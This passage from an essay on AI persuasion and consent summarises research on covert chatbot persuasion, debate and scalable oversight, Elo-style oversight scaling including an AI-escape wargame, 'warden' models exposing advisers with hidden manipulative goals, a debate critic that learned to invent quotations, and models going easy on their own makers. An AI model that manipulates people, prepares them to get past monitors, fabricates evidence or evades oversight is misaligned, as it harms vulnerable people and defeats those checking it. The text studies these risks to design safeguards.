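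Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, although the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. When it did raise the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More frequent mentions didn't seem to make it more persuasive. Users whose earlier conversations suggested more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no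 more persuaded.

If a hospital had an AI system ask the man with epilepsy to join a drug trial, the trial would be the subject of the conversation and he would have to give an answer. That is closer to the open conversation that moved people by 21 points. The covert result is a better guide to the weeks before the request, when no monitor has arrived and a health app might mention the trial in passing, just as officers may influence a suspect before his appropriate adult arrives. Passing mentions may achieve little, but romance fraudsters give a victim sustained attention for months, and neither experiment tested an AI system that did the same.

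### What people notice

Participants in these experiments were poor at judging whether they were being told the truth. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether the other party had lied or made things up, their answers had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. An automated system that checked each claim against the web could find errors that participants missed, but it would not have detected a persuader who pressed someone too hard using only true statements.

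Users of the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues built rated it, on average, as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than users of the ordinary version rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it. The difference is too small to help any one person. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the covert chatbot would rate it as more inclined to persuade than a random user of the ordinary one would rate theirs only about 54% of the time. The equivalent figure for the open conversation is about 86%.

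Velez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that independent auditors could catch covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions have become more political. An auditor can put the same question to a system hundreds of times, but a consent monitor hears one conversation with one patient and has nothing to compare it with.

All these ratings came from the people being persuaded. A monitor who reads the conversation calmly might do better, or she might do worse, like the students who only imagined handing over their phones and underestimated how hard it was to refuse. If an AI system had prepared the patient in earlier conversations, the monitor would see only sensible answers, as the staff at Miss P's branch did.

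### An AI system that knows a third party is coming

None of these AI experiments included a third party. They measured opinions and small donations, and the researchers did not choose participants because they were vulnerable. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups, but all their participants were English-fluent adults who had signed up for online studies. It is hard to guess how the results would apply to a man with a learning disability. Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour might persuade him more easily because he can't weigh them, or he might stop reading.

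Bank fraud involves real third parties, persuaders who plan for them and many vulnerable victims, all of which those experiments lack. But the persuaders in the reported cases were mostly human, and nobody assigned the bank staff at random.

Researchers could combine the two by adding a third party to the donation experiment. After the chat, an independent person would talk to each participant in private before the participant decided how much to give. The researchers would tell half of the AI systems about this conversation in advance. If people gave more when the AI system had been told, that would suggest it had prepared them for the third party. The transcripts would show whether it had supplied them with answers. Judging by the spread of donations in the original experiment, the researchers would need roughly 1,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference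 of 5p.

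## Whether a human intermediary can keep up with a superhuman persuader

Suppose a hospital has an AI system ask the man with epilepsy, by text message, to join a drug trial, while a consent monitor sits beside him and reads along. The system writes faster than either of them can read, and it can answer every doubt with another fact about epilepsy. There is a simple argument that the monitor cannot protect him:

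1. A third party protects someone by judging whether the persuasion is fair.
2. Judging persuasion takes about as much skill as persuading does.
3. The AI system has far more of that skill than any human.
4. So a human third party cannot protect anyone from it.

The AI system may also persuade the monitor. She reads the same messages as the patient, and if they convince her that the trial is his best chance, she will countersign his consent in good faith, which would leave him worse off than if he had been alone.

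The third premise is partly a forecast. AI already beats expert persuaders, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that its lead over coached debaters disappeared when it was held to human speed and length. A hospital could therefore make the system much less persuasive just by limiting how much it writes. But AI is improving quickly, and a safeguard should still work in a few years, so it is wiser to grant this premise and examine the other two.

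### Protections that need no equal skill

A third party can protect someone without judging the persuasion. A bank employee who holds every unusual payment for two days will stop some frauds even if she believes every customer's story.

A hospital could refuse to enrol anyone until a week after the request. The persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded months later, though nobody knows how much of it fades in a week. A strong persuader would try to stop it fading, perhaps by messaging the patient every evening or warning him that he will have doubts and that they will pass. The asker must therefore be unable to contact him during that week. Even then, if the system has convinced him that waiting is dangerous, he may beg the hospital to make an exception.

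A meeting without the persuader lets the patient speak freely, but he may repeat its arguments, or even listen to it through headphones, as some fraud victims do. The meeting can also protect the third party if she has not read the persuader's messages, because it can then reach her only through the patient, who will probably repeat its arguments less skilfully. But she can't notice false statements in messages she hasn't read, so it would be better for one person to check the messages and another to meet the patient.

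A third party with a fixed checklist does not have to weigh arguments. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) illustrates how effective a fixed demand can be. A request for a table, about 20 words long, which users could paste in without any skill, stopped all twelve AI models tested from favouring sponsored products, except where the product was harmful. A seller who expected the request could still train a model to fill in the table misleadingly, and an AI system with access to the third party's checklist could prepare the patient to pass every item.

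The safest items for a monitor to check are therefore facts that persuasion cannot change, such as how risky the trial is, who profits if the patient joins, and whether he has discussed it with someone who knows him. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalized AI advice, recommends that the screen always show which outcome the adviser is promoting, whose objective that serves, and which personal details it used. It also warns that disclosure alone may not protect people, so a monitor would also need to act on the answers.

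The third party's power to block helps most if she must use it whenever an item on the list fails. If she decides case by case, the system only has to persuade her. It can also try again elsewhere. Suppose each monitor wrongly passes an unsound consent one time in ten. An asker who can approach a new monitor after every refusal will more likely than not succeed by the seventh attempt. A block should therefore apply to the patient at other hospitals too, for a fixed period.

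Finally, the hospital could treat refusal as the default. The patient would join only if, after the week had passed, he contacted somebody other than the asker and said he wanted to. If he forgot, lost interest or felt unsure, he would not join. A persuader could weaken this safeguard by making the last step easy, for instance by drafting the message for him. The default must also be the option that protects the person, which is not always refusal. When police ask Sean whether he wants a solicitor, it is safer for the solicitor to come unless he insists otherwise.

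None of these rules requires the third party to be as clever as the AI system, so the first premise is not generally true. But the rules also obstruct willing people. A man with a learning disability who wants to join may find the extra step harder than other patients do, and may need help to say yes, so the rules are worth imposing only on the riskier requests.

### Judges who know less than their advisers

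Experiments can test the second premise, that judging persuasion takes comparable skill. Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves often give a judge a question with two possible answers. The judge hears either one AI adviser, which may be defending the wrong answer, or two advisers defending opposite answers, which the researchers call debate.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof that a judge with limited computing power can settle extremely hard questions by hearing two advisers debate, if both argue perfectly. Roughly, an honest adviser can keep narrowing the dispute until it rests on one small step, and the judge needs only enough skill to check that step. Real advisers don't argue perfectly, and few disputes about whether to join a drug trial can be narrowed to one step that a judge could check.

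Early experiments were more encouraging about two opposed advisers than about one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. They were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with one AI adviser and 88% with two opposed ones. When the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate with one adviser and more accurate with two. Part of this success came from a tool that marked which quotations from the story were genuine.

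Debate helped much less when the advisers had no hidden text to quote from. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only AI judges, on nine tasks that included mathematics and science questions. The judges always did better with two opposed advisers than with one. But when they could see everything the advisers saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. When a lone adviser chose which answer to defend, it convinced the judges equally well whether it was right or wrong.

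The largest recent test with human judges had similar results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technical developments. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, acted as advisers.

| What the judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
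| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two opposed advisers, with several judges' votes weighted and combined | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Hearing two advisers did help the judges, but they began below the 50% that guessing would give and finished only a little above it. They started so low partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the subject. The single adviser defended the false answer half the time, so its effects on their accuracy largely cancelled out. Results were mixed for AI judges weaker than the advisers: GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. A hospital therefore can't assume that a cheap AI judge would do better than the monitor.

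Rhetorical tricks can still work when there are two opposing advisers. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions one side used a trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was a hard test for debate, because the researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI model and left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the trick.

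The critic can itself mislead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI critic trained to persuade a deliberately weakened judge learned to invent quotations from its opponent, and the judge often believed it. A monitor who hears a second adviser would need to check that adviser's quotations too, which software could do for her.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess computer code and logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the judge did less checking when a critic took part. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

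So the second premise is too strong only if somebody competent argues the other side, and most requests for consent lack such a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is like a judge with a single adviser, and that human judges in that position often go wrong because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence. The hospital could give the man with epilepsy a second AI system, instructed to make the best honest case for staying out of the trial, and one message from it might be enough.

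All these experiments used questions with a right answer, but whether he should join the trial depends on what he values. A second adviser would also do little about his fear of losing his neurologist.

### A rating model of unequal contests

Chess players have ratings that predict how often the weaker of two players will win. If the stronger player's rating is higher by some gap, the weaker player's chance is

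P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Under the Elo rating system used in chess, two players with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning. A player rated 200 points lower than her opponent has about a 24% chance, which falls to about 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. If consent worked like chess and the AI system were rated 400 points above the monitor, the monitor would win one contest in eleven, protecting two of every 22 patients whom the system was pressing into a trial.

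AI researchers use the same formula. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters with it, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied it to four games in which one AI model tries to catch or resist another. They then calculated how well an overseer would do against a model whose general ability was 400 points higher, allowing it to use models of intermediate strength as stepping stones:

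| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The same gap in general ability therefore matters much more in some games than in others. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, presumably because a stronger opponent cancels out each debater's gain. The result is still modest, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

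Engels and colleagues also allow for tasks where extra ability eventually stops helping. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much cleverer than the other. Checking whether a week has passed is a similar task. A monitor can do it as well as any AI system could, so a system that is 400 points better at argument has no advantage unless it can persuade her not to apply the rule.

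Consent also differs from chess because the weaker side can usually walk away without losing anything. The monitor can help a patient do that without answering the system's arguments. The exception is a patient with a lot to lose by refusing, such as one whose only hope of treatment is the trial.

A rating records only wins and losses, so every refusal would count as a win for the monitor. She could get a perfect score by turning everyone away, including people who understood the trial and wanted to join. The model also assumes the two sides have opposite goals. An AI system trained to seek only sound consent would usually share the monitor's goal, and its greater skill would help her.

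The formula overstates the monitor's chances in one respect, because it describes a single contest. A persuader that can return later or move on to another patient doesn't need to win every contest. Nobody has yet measured a rating gap between an AI persuader and a human third party, so the 9% is the result of one assumption, not an estimate of how monitors would perform.

### A million requests a day

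Even a monitor who could match the AI system could attend only one conversation at a time, while the system can hold thousands. Suppose AI systems make a million requests a day that call for a third party, and each takes ten minutes. That is about 167,000 hours of work a day, or about 20,800 eight-hour shifts. If each person worked 220 days a year, the service would need about 35,000 staff. Each would deal with 48 people in a shift without a break, and by the fortieth would probably be signing without checking. By comparison, police in England and Wales recorded a need for an appropriate adult only about 57,000 times in the year to March 2019.

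An institution could reserve human third parties for the most serious 1% of requests, which would take about 208 shifts a day. It should use a fixed rule, based on what the person stands to lose, to decide which requests count as serious. If the asker's own system made that decision, it could describe a risky request as routine.

It could also check the rest at random. Checking 5% of a million requests takes about 1,040 shifts. If an asker pressured a hundred people, there would be a 99% chance that a monitor saw at least one of those conversations, provided the asker could not tell which ones she was watching. Random checks can therefore catch an asker that often behaves badly. But on average, 95 of those hundred people would have had no monitor with them, so the checks protect them only if the risk of being caught deters the asker or if somebody later undoes their consent.

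### An AI advocate

An AI system working for the person asked to consent could attend every conversation and read as fast as the persuader writes. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far. In it, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with the help of an AI adviser. In half the conversations the adviser had a hidden goal, for instance to sell a poor fund that paid the broker a high fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI system that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but could not block anything.

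Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. In simulations where AI models also played the people being advised, advisers achieved the hidden goal in 34.7% of conversations with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. This is good evidence against the second premise, because recognising manipulation took much less ability than the premise implies.

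The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment task, for example, the warden treated honest advice about average returns as possible manipulation. Half of the advisers in the experiment had a hidden goal, probably far more than in ordinary life. If only 20 of 1,000 advisers had one, a warden with the same error rates would prevent about 7 bad decisions and spoil about 84 good ones. It would prevent more bad decisions than it caused only if at least a fifth of advisers were manipulative. Some of the spoiled decisions would matter little, since people who refused an honest request for folder access often offered to send the files they thought necessary.

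The experiment doesn't show how a warden would fare against a persuader that had prepared for it. The adviser was an ordinary model following an instruction, and it never saw the warnings. A company that lost sales because of wardens would have a strong incentive to train a system to get past them, much as fraudsters coach their victims to get past bank staff.

An advocate that bargains for someone needs more ability than one that only warns them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI models bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In two versions of the market, a weaker model represented a random half of the employees. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model as seller and $38 with the weaker one. People with the stronger model also completed about two more deals on average. Yet the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically,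 at 4.05 out of 7 with the stronger model and 4.06 with the weaker one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports similar losses for people with weaker agents in simulated consumer markets. If Anna's advocate had to negotiate with the hospital over her aftercare, she might get a bad arrangement and never find out.

### Whose side the advocate is on

A patient's advocate and the hospital's persuader could well run on the same company's model. In the Waller-Edwards case, one solicitor acted for the bank and both borrowers, and the same could happen with AI on a much larger scale.

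A shared maker is not always a problem. In Wachowiak and colleagues' human experiment, the warden and the adviser were both Google models, and the warden still exposed a goal that the researchers had given the adviser. The danger is greater if the maker has an interest in the answer. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models to discuss 206 news stories that reflected badly on AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were softer on their own makers than on other companies, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this. The bias was so slight that it took a large statistical test to establish. If an AI company asked to use someone's medical records for training, he could not tell from one conversation that an advocate made by the same company was going easy on the request.

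Advocates may also share the persuader's blind spots. Suppose an advocate misses one manipulation in ten. A second advocate would cut this to one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but would not help if they made the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reviews research finding that models also tend to prefer their own writing and that of similar systems.

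Money may divide an advocate's loyalty even if it has no link to the persuader. A solicitor is a fiduciary, with a legal duty to put the client's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that chat assistants owe their users no such duty, and proposes that they at least be required to disclose conflicts of interest. Under the stricter standard in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a company must remove a conflict if it can, prevent it from affecting the advice if it can't, and otherwise stop the activity. This standard is harder to apply to an AI assistant than to a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but a company may train an assistant partly on what keeps people using it, and current methods can't easily separate that aim from the rest of the assistant's judgement.

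Several proposals would have the user own the advocate. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want people to have AI agents that are independent of the big internet platforms and run on the user's own devices or in a private, encrypted part of a data centre. They argue that this would require public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from blocking these agents. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) makes a similar case, and *Meet Your Loyal AI Defender*, from the American consumer group Consumer Reports, describes an agent that looks after a shopper before and after a purchase.

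*Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes a personal AI system that imitates its owner's personality, values and preferences, so that its goals match the owner's. Supporters who replied to the essay hoped many such systems would help people cope better with the next few years of AI. Sceptics doubted that a model small enough to run at home could keep up with the best commercial ones. They also feared it would flatter its owner, and asked which of the owner's conflicting wishes it should follow.

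The proposal has a more specific flaw for vulnerable people, because a system modelled on them may copy the habits that put them at risk. Sean tends to agree with whatever people suggest, and a faithful copy of him would do the same. The man with epilepsy wants to please his neurologist, so a system modelled on him might help him do that. Their advocates should respect what they value without copying those habits. The designer has to decide which traits are values and which are risky habits, and this gives the designer some of the power of a guardian.

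An advocate seems most likely to keep up with a superhuman persuader if it only has to give warnings, since a cheap and fairly weak model can already do that in a simple test. It seems least likely to keep up if the persuader knows about it, or if the same company profits from both. A hospital could reduce the risk from shared profits by using an advocate model from a different company and testing it regularly with staged requests, some manipulative and some honest.

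A system that warns patients about manipulation would still need people to help them act on the warnings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that showed users which manipulative tactics an AI system was using on them. The interface helped some users resist, but most responses showed no resistance. Users were about six times as likely to dispute the AI system's advice as to challenge its motives. A man who finds it hard to refuse his neurologist may read a warning, believe it and agree anyway. A monitor sitting beside him can notice that he has stopped typing, close the laptop and ask whether he would like her to tell the hospital no, all without having to out-argue the AI system.
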